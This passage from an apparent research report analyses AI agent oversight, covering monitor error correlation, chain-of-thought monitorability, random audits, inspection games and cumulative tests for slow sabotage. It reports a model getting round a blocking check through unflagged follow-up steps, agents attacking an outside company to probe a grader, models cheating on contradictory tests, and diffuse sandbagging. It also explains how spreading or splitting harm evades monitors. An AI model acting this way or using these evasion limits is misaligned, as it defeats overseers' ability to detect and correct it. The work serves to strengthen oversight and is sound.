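Other panels have given similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model configurations to judge labels for online shopping and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so panels can be useful. Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two votes by one measure and between four and seven by another. Replacing at most two members of a small panel increased its effective size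 by 25% to 56% and made it slightly more accurate, so choosing models carefully may improve a panel more than adding models does.

A safety system can block an action if any monitor flags it, instead of requiring a majority. Harmful actions then get through only if every monitor misses them, but each extra monitor adds its own false alarms. The worst combination is a group of monitors that miss the same harmful actions and flag different harmless ones, because reviewers get much more work and recall barely improves.

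Better models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as capabilities grew. As models improve, each new monitor may therefore miss fewer problems but also catch fewer of those that existing monitors miss. All of these studies used questions or labels rather than agent actions, so organisations still need to measure how often their monitors miss the same actions.

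### When an agent's reasoning reveals less

Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading this reasoning revealed far more than reading the model's actions and final outputs alone. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, meaning a monitor could usually work out from the record how the model had behaved.

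In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the reasoning generally did worse on Astra, as did those that read the full trajectory of reasoning and actions. Monitors that read only the actions did better, though some of that improvement came from flaws in the tests. Astra was harder to monitor mainly because it wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed.

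Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that without it, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the estimate was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the 31-minute estimate too high.

In tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. Monitors that saw the full trajectory generally caught more than those that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI uses full-trajectory monitoring for Astra in practice.

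A less monitorable model could still cause less undetected harm if it misbehaves less often. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks and found 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. If Astra does misbehave about half as often, the monitor's miss rate could double without more harm going undetected. But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought, so some of the drop may only mean that Astra's reasoning revealed less. Astra also did better in tests that measured its actions directly, such as the one on refusals, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

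Anthropic's auto mode classifier does not read the agent's reasoning, so shorter reasoning should affect it less. Anthropic considers this kind of check complementary to reading the chain of thought. The classifier may block an action by a model that hides its intentions, and the chain of thought may reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. Monitors that read different evidence should also be less likely to miss the same things, though an organisation would have to measure this. OpenAI warns that similar declines in future models would probably soon make it much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

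## Random audits and what a clean result proves

Because audits include actions that no monitor flagged, they can show how much harm the other checks miss. If auditors choose the actions at random, they can draw a conclusion about all the actions they sampled from. When they find no harm, that conclusion is often weaker than people expect.

### The chance of finding anything

An audited action reveals harm if it is harmful and the auditor recognises this. For a random action, the chance of both is the harmful share times the auditor's recall. The audit finds nothing only if this fails to happen for every action in the sample, so:

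chance of finding at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − recall × harmful share)^sample size

If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the auditors recognise every case, 1,000 audits find at least one about 9.5% of the time. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 audits. Imperfect auditors need more:

| Auditors' recall | Chance that 1,000 audits find harm | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 30,000 |
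| 50% | 4.9% | 60,000 |
| 13.6% | 1.4% | 220,000 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Auditors with ten minutes per action and the full record should do better, but an organisation would have to measure how much better. Financial auditors have the same problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB (the US regulator for audits of listed companies), warns that an auditor may examine a false entry and fail to recognise it, in which case even examining every item would not help.

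Common failures are much easier to find. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits for AI laboratories in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If 25% of such audits would fail, 17 random ones have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. One audit can also cover hundreds of agent runs.

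In the running example, harm is far rarer, at one action in a million. Staff who audited 1,000 random actions a day and recognized every harmful one they saw would need more than eight years for a 95% chance of finding one. The agents would take about 30,000 harmful actions in that time. Random audits are a poor way to catch harm this rare, but they can establish an upper limit on how common it is.

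The formula does not include the total number of actions. PCAOB lists population size as having virtually no effect on the sample an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. So 30,000 audits reveal as much about the harmful share among 10 billion actions as among 10 million, which is an advantage over most other kinds of oversight. But the same share means more harmful actions at higher volume, so an organisation that wants to show that their daily number is below a fixed limit has to enlarge its sample in proportion to the volume.

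### The rule of three

Suppose auditors examine n random actions and find no harm. They may have been lucky, so the harmful share could still be above zero. A common approach is to work out the largest share that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − harmful share)^n = 0.05

If a large random sample of n actions contains no detected problems, the 95% upper limit on the true problem rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. If auditors miss some problems, the limit is about 3/(n × recall), where recall is the fraction of problems they catch.

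Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit for this risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Financial auditors use nearly the same arithmetic. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company procedure may accept the procedure after finding no failures in 60 items. The rule gives the same limit, since 3/60 is 5%.

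Tests of AI agents often use much smaller samples. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of office tasks such as correcting the price in a contract. On many tasks, the agent did no damage in eight runs, but the upper limit on its damage rate is still 36.9%, by a slightly stricter calculation than the rule of three. After 16 clean runs, the limit is still 20.6%. On one task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, it would complete eight runs without damage about a third of the time.

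If the staff in the running example audit 1,000 random actions in a day and find nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 harmful actions a day. After 30 clean days, this upper limit falls to 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 a day. If the auditors recognise only half of the harm they see, the limit is 2,000 a day. The true number in the example is 10 a day, but a month of audits would probably look much the same if it were 100.

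The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit out of caution can backfire when later decisions depend on it. For example, an organisation that compared two models by their upper limits would tend to prefer whichever it had audited more. The article recommends combining the sample with all other evidence about the risk and considering the full range of remaining uncertainty. For agents, the other evidence could include past incidents and tests of similar models.

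The limit also applies only to the kind of activity the auditors sampled, so a clean month provides little evidence about a new model version or a new task. If harm tends to come from a few agents, 1,000 consecutive actions by one agent are closer to one observation than to 1,000. Auditors may still be tempted to sample this way, because each action is easier to understand in context.

### Measuring recall with planted cases

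Planted cases can test auditors as well as reviewers, which gives an estimate of recall for these formulas. Suppose auditors find no real harm in 30,000 actions and catch 40 of 50 planted cases. Their estimated recall is 80%, so the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is one in 8,000. But with only 50 planted cases, their true recall could plausibly be as low as 67%, which would raise the limit to one in 6,700. Even if auditors catch all of 20 planted cases, the rule of three implies that they may still miss up to about 15% of harmful actions.

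A bigger uncertainty is how closely the planted cases resemble real harm. If recall is 80% on planted cases but 10% on real harm, the true limit is one in 1,000. Recall could be close to zero for harm too small to recognise in a single action. An organisation can get more realistic cases through what Bodkin and colleagues, citing a proposal by Chan and colleagues, call oversight red-teaming. It directs an AI system to subvert research and checks whether the oversight it uses in practice would catch this.

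Where the organisation plants a case also matters. Adding it to the auditors' pile tests only the auditors, while staging a harmless imitation in the agents' working environment also tests whether the action reaches the log. Auditors cannot find an action missing from the log by sampling the log. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that auditors cannot find unpaid bills a company failed to record by sampling the ones it did record. They can instead start from later payments and check whether the company had recorded each debt. For agents, auditors could sample changed files or network traffic and trace each item back to a logged action. When testing company procedures, financial auditors ordinarily count an item they cannot examine as a failure, and an organisation could treat gaps in its logs the same way.

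### Auditing dangerous actions more often

Uniform sampling gives every action the same chance of an audit, so auditors spend most of their time on actions that could do little damage. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to examine every item for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling, such as one that could make the accounts materially wrong by itself. They can sort the remaining items into groups, for example by value, and sample each group separately, or make an item's chance of selection proportional to its size.

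Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million actions each day could do serious damage because they change production systems, and staff can audit 1,000 actions:

| How staff divide 1,000 audits | Chance of auditing a given high-risk action | Chance of auditing a given other action |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Half to each group | 5% | 0.005% |
| All to the high-risk group | 10% | 0% |

If staff divide their audits equally between the high-risk group and all other actions, they are 500 times as likely to examine a given high-risk action as they would be under uniform sampling, and half as likely to examine any other given action. Even with a crude ranking, this works better than uniform sampling as long as more than one in 1,000 seriously harmful actions falls in the high-risk group. A random ranking would put one in 1,000 there.

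Auditing only the high-risk group is much more dangerous. The ranking may treat reading a file as low-risk when some files contain passwords. Auditors would then never find that kind of harm, and their results would stay clean even if it became common. The PCAOB requires that every item in the population an auditor samples have a chance of being selected. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want some audits to be random, partly so that an organisation can follow trends over time.

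Auditors who sample groups at different rates have to weight each audited action by the number of actions it represents. With the equal split, that number is 20 for high-risk actions and about 20,000 for the others. Two harmful actions among the high-risk audits therefore suggest a daily total of about 40 in that group, while two among the other audits suggest about 40,000.

A ranking may also fail because the agent can influence it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied audits that focus on the factors a model reports as influences on its answer. A simulated rational agent responded by leaving factors out of its report. Setting a minimum audit rate that applied regardless of the report restored truthful reporting. Real language models shifted in the same direction, strongly when the researchers spelled out the incentive and more weakly over repeated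 rounds. An organisation that ranks actions by the agent's own descriptions could have the same problem.

### When the other side knows about the audits

An agent that means to do harm may choose when to act, so auditors cannot always treat harm as random. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, originally for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which now includes accounting and environmental protection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes the field from quality control, where no opponent acts strategically.

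The basic condition for deterrence, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives, compares obeying the rules with breaking them. Take the payoff for obeying as zero. Breaking the rules brings a gain if nobody detects it and a penalty if somebody does, so its expected value is:

(1 − chance of detection) × gain − chance of detection × penalty

Obeying is the better choice when this is negative, which means:

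chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

To deter violations, inspectors have to catch more than half of them if the penalty equals the gain, and more than 5% if the penalty is 19 times the gain. If auditors review 0.01% of actions and catch every violation they review, the penalty has to be about 10,000 times the gain. If they miss half of the violations they review, it has to be about 20,000 times the gain. False accusations raise the requirement further, because people who obey the rules may still be penalised. Inspectors also need to check more of the actions where breaking the rules brings the largest gain, which may not be the actions that would damage the organisation most.

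Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, checking 5% of passengers makes dodging the fare cost as much on average as paying it. Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. An agent that can tell which sessions auditors will examine has the same advantage.

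Predictable timing is also a problem. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and an opponent who can count them. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two days, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from an undetected violation. The inspector should use it on the first day only a third of the time, because the opponent can safely break the rules once it is gone. If the inspector commits to this random schedule, the opponent obeys as long as an inspection remains. Staff who use up their 1,000 audits by noon every day leave the afternoon unaudited. They can avoid this problem and the Munich one by drawing the sample after the day's actions, but they will then find any harm later.

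Repeated audits are most useful for faults that persist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a fault 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault, and three yearly audits have a 68.6% chance if the fault is still there each time. An agent's action happens only once, but it may leave behind something harmful, such as a password in a shared folder, which auditors have more than one chance to find if they check for it.

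### Whether audits deter AI systems

Deterrence works only on an agent that expects a penalty, cares about it and changes its behaviour to avoid it. A company can end an agent's session or withdraw the model, but the model may not mind either. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most deployed AI systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. Giving them such preferences to make penalties work could backfire, because a system that wants to keep operating may resist shutdown or hide its defects.

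There is little experimental evidence that the prospect of an audit deters current models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution could not pass every test. In half of the 600 episodes, they also told the models that a human auditor would review every file change. This had no reliable effect on cheating, though the threat was weak because it mentioned no penalty. When they instead added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, no model cheated in 280 further episodes. Clearer instructions seem to have mattered much more than the prospect of review.

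*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which the worst offender received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, so it was not typical, but the result suggests that an agent's instructions can outweigh the sanctions it receives. *Deviant Machines* (2026) found no sign in records of AI incidents that the systems had anticipated sanctions.

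Expecting an audit can even give agents a reason to do harm. Graber (2026) explains in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* that many agents in the July 2026 incident believed a grader would check how they had reached their answers. They attacked an outside company largely to learn about the grader or find solutions that would satisfy it. The version of the grader that OpenAI was actually running did not make this check.

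Penalties during training are different because they can change a model's behaviour even if it never anticipates them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this sense, meaning only that training makes a behaviour more likely. In classical deterrence theory, a 20% chance of a fine of 5 should deter as well as a 2% chance of a fine of 50. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small language models with random audits that penalised them for earning more reward than the quality of their answers justified. With the expected fine held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% made AI judges prefer the model's answers about four percentage points more often, and the rare, severe audits barely did better than no audits.

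This weakens the case for making up for 0.01% coverage with a penalty 10,000 times the gain. Each training run in the experiment produced about 307,000 answers, so audits at that rate would have examined only about 31 of them. Much larger models may learn more from each penalty, but they would still need to receive some.

Wang and colleagues also found that random audits worked about as well per audit as targeted ones. When they audited only answers above a suspicion threshold, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, a first sign that models were learning to avoid the audit. *Deviant Machines* warns that training penalties may teach evasion if they depend on the same signals monitors use.

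Tougher penalties can also weaken the case for auditing. Audits cost money, and they look wasteful when they seldom find anything. In the equilibrium of Agarwal and colleagues' model, a tougher penalty leads the auditor to audit less and leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. An organisation can avoid this by committing to a minimum audit rate and keeping to it through long periods of clean results.

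Audits may still deter the people who run agents, because those people have jobs and reputations to lose. But an organisation with 0.01% coverage would be unwise to count on audits to deter the agents themselves, and should value them mainly for what they reveal.

### One catch as evidence about every copy

Large numbers of agents also give the overseer an advantage when the agents are copies of one model. The copies share the same training, so they are likely to behave alike in similar situations. Catching one of 10,000 copies misbehaving is therefore evidence about all of them, whereas a company that catches one employee stealing learns little about the others. The overseer can then withdraw or retrain the model, which deals with every copy at once.

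Ozer and Nti found that cheating varied widely between models. Two Claude models never cheated in 120 episodes each, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its episodes. Catching GPT-5.6 once would have been good reason to suspect its other solutions to such tasks. Copies of the same model can still behave differently if their instructions differ, as the effect of the one added sentence shows.

If attempts at harm are independent, the chance that all of them escape is:

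(1 − chance of detection per attempt)^number of attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one in 300 is about 95%. Weak oversight can therefore uncover a widespread problem. With the example monitor, which has 24% recall, 11 attempts are enough for the same confidence if reviewers recognise every attempt it flags. With audits alone, at 0.01% coverage, it would take about 30,000.

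Harmful attempts are discovered sooner when more copies are running. Suppose each copy makes one attempt every 1,000 days. A fleet of 10,000 makes 300 attempts in 30 days, while a fleet of 100 takes more than eight years to make that many. But the larger fleet does no less harm before discovery. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being detected, an average of 99 succeed before the first is caught, whatever the size of the fleet.

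The organisation also has to treat any harmful action it catches as evidence about the model. The PCAOB notes that auditors who find fraud ordinarily need to consider the implications more broadly than if they had found an error. If a team blocks a harmful command, records it as a bug and restarts the agents, it loses most of the benefit of catching it.

### Why a single rare attempt can escape

This advantage depends on many attempts. A single attempt with a 1% chance of detection goes undetected 99% of the time, even if 10,000 copies are running. A model might behave well in billions of ordinary actions and do harm only when a rare opportunity arises, such as access to the system that holds an organisation's backups. Because all the copies share this disposition, clean audits are misleading, since almost all of them come from situations in which no copy would have misbehaved. The rule of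 three still gives a correct upper limit on the share of harmful actions, but even 3 million clean audits, let alone 30,000, cannot bring that limit close to one disastrous action in 10 billion.

Many attempts can also escape detection together if they are not independent. Suppose a monitor always recognises 1% of possible attack methods and never recognises the rest. An attempt that uses a random method has a 1% chance of being caught. But if 300 copies all use the same randomly chosen method, the chance that all of them escape is 99%, compared with about 5% if each copy chose independently.

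For rare actions that could do irreparable damage, PCAOB's advice to examine every item too important to leave to sampling is more suitable than random samples, which are inappropriate here. If there are only 200 such actions a day, staff can examine each one before it takes effect and still have 800 reviews left for other work. This protects the organisation only if it has correctly identified those actions and its reviewers can recognise the harmful ones.

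## Sabotage spread over many small steps

Reviewing every dangerous action before it takes effect works only if at least one action looks dangerous by itself. Serious harm can also come from many steps that a reviewer would approve one at a time. Sometimes the steps are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent might copy a private file into a working folder and later publish the folder. Copying the file is harmless, and publishing the folder would be too if the file were not in it. In other cases, every step does a little harm. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) begins its list of pathways to catastrophic harm with "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, without any single piece of work having to be bad enough for anyone to object.

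### What single-action checks missed at OpenAI

OpenAI paused a long-running model after its harmless-looking steps added up to an unacceptable result. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction got in their way, but this one often kept trying. In one task described in OpenAI's July 2026 account, a check blocked the model's attempt to get information it was not supposed to have. The model then tried to get the same information through further steps that the check did not flag as a violation. Because the check examined one action at a time, it could not connect those steps with the blocked attempt.

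The model was trying to finish its task, and nothing in the account suggests sabotage. It wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the check, so a monitor that read the whole record could find the intention there. The monitor would have much less evidence if a model did not state its aim.

OpenAI retrained the model, added the trajectory monitor, turned the incidents into new tests, and gave users a better view of what the model had done in long sessions. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would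 have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. If the command had worked, that case might have been rated more severe.

The replay is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no recall figure, the model could behave differently each time it ran a task, and the company had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but it relied partly on the same monitor to detect any.

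Reading whole trajectories works best when the steps together have a recognisable meaning. If each step is very slightly worse than normal, there may be no passage that reveals the harm, and the overseer has to rely on statistics.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores follow bell curves as before, but harmful steps score on average only 0.05 standard deviations higher than harmless ones, instead of 3. A single harmful step would then be almost undetectable, since a threshold that flags 1 in 10,000 harmless steps would flag about 1.2 in 10,000 harmful ones.

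Adding up the scores helps, because over n steps the shift grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with the square root of n:

total shift = (n × 0.05) ÷ √n = 0.05 × √n

The total shift is 0.5 standard deviations of the total after 100 linked steps, and 5 after 10,000. If the overseer sets a threshold that flags one harmless trajectory in 10,000, the monitor catches about 90% of trajectories with a shift of 5 standard deviations.

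The same arithmetic limits how much harm an agent can do unnoticed. Suppose it has to keep the total shift below some value D. The shift per step then has to stay below D/√n. If harm is proportional to the shift, the most it can do is:

undetected harm ∝ n × (D ÷ √n) = D × √n

An agent that spreads sabotage over 100 times as many steps can do only 10 times as much harm without being detected, and it has to cut the harm in each step to a tenth.

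Communication theory has a similar result. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves that a sender using random noise to hide that a message exists can send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a channel. If the sender tries to send more, either an observer notices or the receiver can't read the message. As n grows, the number of hidden bits per use shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing. The square-root limit likewise slows the growth of undetected harm but doesn't stop it.

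The limit also depends on the harm in each step being proportional to the shift it causes in the score. If halving the harm cut the shift to a quarter, 100 times as many steps would allow about 32 times as much undetected harm. If the harm did not affect the score at all, that many steps would allow 100 times as much.

### The same steps in 100 separate records

The calculation assumes that the overseer knows which steps belong together. Suppose the 10,000 steps are split into 100 records of 100 steps each, and nothing links them. The total shift in each record is then only 0.5. The overseer also has to run 100 tests instead of one, so each test can have a false-alarm rate of only one in a million if the overall rate is to stay at one in 10,000. The monitor would then have about a 0.1% chance of flagging at least one of the 100 records, compared with 90% for the single long record.

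In general, splitting the steps evenly over m unlinked records divides the shift in each record by √m. Even if the threshold stayed the same, 100 records would allow 10 times as much undetected harm as one record. In the extreme case, a system checks only single actions and so has as many records as steps. Undetected harm can then grow in direct proportion to the number of steps.

The overseer can recover all of this evidence by adding the 100 totals, which brings the shift back to 5. To do this, the overseer needs one number from each record and a way to tell which records belong together.

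### A running total that raises an alarm

A total over a fixed number of steps has a practical weakness, because nobody knows when harm will start. If 10,000 harmful steps follow 50,000 harmless ones, the total shift over all 60,000 is only about 2. The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by forgetting long stretches in which nothing seemed wrong. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have used it for jobs such as controlling the moisture in tobacco. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give the rule, which for scores that average zero is:

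new total = max(0, old total + score − reference value)

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The best reference value here is 0.025, half the shift the overseer wants to detect. Harmless steps then lower the total by 0.025 on average, and harmful steps raise it by the same amount. Since the total can't fall below zero, months of good behaviour can't offset later sabotage.

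Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation for the average number of steps before an alarm:

average steps = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average score minus the reference value, and b is the threshold plus 1.166. For harmless steps Δ is −0.025, and allowing one false alarm per million steps gives a threshold of about 142. For harmful steps Δ is +0.025, and the same threshold gives an alarm after about 4,900 steps. An alarm based on single steps with the same false-alarm rate takes an average of about 780,000 steps. An agent in the running example takes 1,000 actions a day, so the delays are about five days and more than two years, respectively.

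The table gives the results for other shifts, with the CUSUM test tuned to each one. The last column multiplies the shift by the number of steps to measure the harm done before the alarm.

| Shift per step | Steps until CUSUM alarm | Steps until single-step alarm | Harm before CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 11,000 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 95,000 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 610,000 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 4,900 | 780,000 | 250 |
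| 0.01 | 61,000 | 950,000 | 610 |

Slower harm takes so much longer to detect that more of it accumulates before it is found. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the detection delay as roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per step. If the scores follow a bell curve, this evidence is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the evidence per step to a quarter and makes detection take roughly four times as long.

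An overseer who doesn't know how quickly harm will build up can't tune a single test to it. The test for a shift of 0.05 would take about 146 steps to detect a shift of 1, while a better-tuned test needs 24. A single blatant action with a score of 5 would also add little to a total that has to reach 142 to trigger the alarm. It therefore makes sense to keep the single-step alarm and run several CUSUM tests beside it, tuned to different shifts.

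False alarms also take up a lot of reviewers' time. One false alarm per million steps means ten a day for a fleet that takes 10 million actions a day. That is far fewer than the 1,000 daily reviews, but each alarm concerns several thousand steps. At the rate of text that Long and colleagues report, one person would need about 90 hours to read 4,900 actions. Ten such alarms would take more than 900 hours to read, but the 20 reviewers have only about 160 hours a day between them. They would have to work from summaries or let an AI system choose which steps they read.

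### When the assumptions fail

The CUSUM test compares the agents' steps with a baseline for normal behaviour, and detecting very small shifts requires a very accurate baseline. If harmless steps average 0.01 instead of the assumed 0, the test gives a false alarm about every 149,000 steps, nearly seven times as often as planned. Estimating the average to within 0.01 takes about 40,000 steps that are known to be harmless, and the organisation has to repeat this whenever it changes the model or gives the agents a different kind of work. If the agents were already doing harm while the organisation measured the baseline, that harm would count as normal. For sandbagged research there may be no baseline, because nobody knows how good the research would otherwise have been.

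Errors in the scores may also be correlated. An agent's consecutive actions often concern the same file or problem, so a monitor that misjudges one may misjudge the next in the same way. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 for neighbouring steps and halves with each further step, the variance of the total triples. The shift after 10,000 steps then falls from 5 to 2.9 standard deviations, and the monitor catches about 20% of harmful trajectories instead of 90%. An overseer can measure this correlation in ordinary records and wait for more steps to compensate.

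Adding up a monitor's scores over many steps can reveal sabotage only if the sabotage affects what the scores measure. A monitor that looks for stolen passwords may give normal scores to an agent that gradually weakens a program's tests. If the sabotage doesn't shift the score at any step, the total provides no evidence of it, even after 10,000 steps.

### Slow theft from nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have studied how errors that affect every measurement in the same direction change the detection of slow losses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, distinguishes abrupt from protracted diversion. In abrupt diversion, someone removes a significant quantity in a single action, while in protracted diversion, small amounts add up to that quantity over an accounting period. For plutonium, a significant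 quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could build a nuclear explosive.

At the end of each period, the plant compares its records with its stock:

missing material = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

A plant's material balance should be zero if nothing is missing, but measurements are never exact. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year with a measurement error of 0.5%. For plutonium, the yearly balance then has a standard deviation of 4 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, the plant must set its alarm threshold at about 6.6 kg. Someone who took 8 kg over the year would escape detection about 36% of the time. Catching the theft 95% of the time would require a standard deviation of 2.4 kg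 or less, which Bonner and colleagues say large plants cannot achieve.

More frequent accounting makes sudden theft easier to catch, because less material passes through the plant in each period. In the 1980s, some experts expected it to help with slow theft too. Later analysis showed that a yearly balance works better than monthly ones against a thief who spreads the loss in the way that is hardest to detect. Researchers then proposed running two CUSUM (cumulative sum) tests together, one tuned to slow losses and one to sudden ones.

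Bonner and colleagues simulated this combination on 12 monthly balances, with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year. The slow thief took 0.3 standard deviations of a monthly balance every month. The sudden thief took 3 standard deviations in the sixth month. They also calculated how well the best possible test would do against the slow thief if it knew the exact pattern of the theft in advance:

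| Correlation between errors in distant months | Slow theft caught by CUSUM pair | Slow theft caught by best possible test | Sudden theft caught by CUSUM pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.33 | 10% | 15% | 76% |
| 0.67 | 7% | 11% | 98% |

Errors in months far apart are correlated when they have a lasting cause, such as an instrument that reads slightly high all year. In the last row, the CUSUM pair catches the slow thief 7% of the time, hardly more often than it raises an alarm when nothing is missing. Even the best possible test would catch the thief only 11% of the time. The top row looks unusually good partly because an error in one month's closing stock appears with the opposite sign in the next month's opening stock, and the two cancel out.

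The reason is that random errors partly cancel when the plant adds measurements together, while a systematic error grows as fast as the loss does. In the agent example, the formula becomes:

total shift = (n × shift) ÷ √(n² × systematic variance + n × random variance)

Suppose the monitor scores all of an agent's database work slightly too high or too low, with a systematic error that has a standard deviation of 0.02. This is tiny compared with the random error of 1 in each score, but it makes a large difference over a long run:

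| Linked steps | Total shift with random error only | Total shift with systematic error too |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 50 | 2.5 |

The total shift can't exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.02, or 2.5, however long the run, so the monitor can't detect harm below a certain level. An agent whose shift per step is small compared with the systematic error can continue undetected indefinitely. Its undetected harm grows in direct proportion to the number of steps, so the square-root limit no longer holds.

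Lowering the floor requires better measurement. An organisation could have a trusted model do the same kind of database work and compare the two sets of scores, which would cancel any error that affects both equally. It could also keep balances, as the nuclear plant does, of things it can count, such as money, computing time or data leaving its network. If the agents' logs account for only 97% of the computing time on the bill, the missing 3% needs an explanation even if every logged action looks normal. But there is no obvious way to keep such a balance for research quality.

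### Does slow harm leave enough time to retrain?

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) gives a reason to worry less about small steps. It calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long time is important. Overseers can then keep sampling the AI system's actions, judging them, and retraining the system on the results. When the work changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the bad decisions add up to much harm. The overseers therefore don't have to predict every dangerous situation in advance.

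Christiano's aim is for the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to be at most a constant times:

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most damage one decision can do, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from an earlier one, and T is the total number of decisions. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with what is at stake.

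Large fleets make this condition harder to meet, because k is measured in decisions, not days. If the organisation in the running example retrains its model once a week, the agents take 70 million actions between retrainings. Even if no action can cost more than one cent, a very bad week could cost $700,000. With 100 times as many agents, it could cost $70 million, unless the organisation also retrains 100 times as often.

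OpenAI's long-running model fits the argument fairly well, because limited access kept the number of decisions small until the company could retrain it.

There are several objections, some of which Christiano raises. One is that the mathematical guarantee holds for convex (bowl-shaped) training problems, but nobody has proved it for neural networks. Christiano expected something similar to hold for them anyway, and knew of no experiments that suggested otherwise.

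A more serious problem is that retraining depends on good judgments. Christiano warns that even if every big change is slow, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Random sampling partly helps. If all the agents drift by 0.05 standard deviations, 1,000 random reviews a day for ten days give 10,000 scores, whose average shifts by 5 standard errors. Overseers can then detect a drift that they couldn't see in any one action. But systematic errors in the reviewers' judgment limit this too, and if only one agent in 100 drifts, the average of the same sample shifts by 0.05 standard errors, which is far too small to notice.

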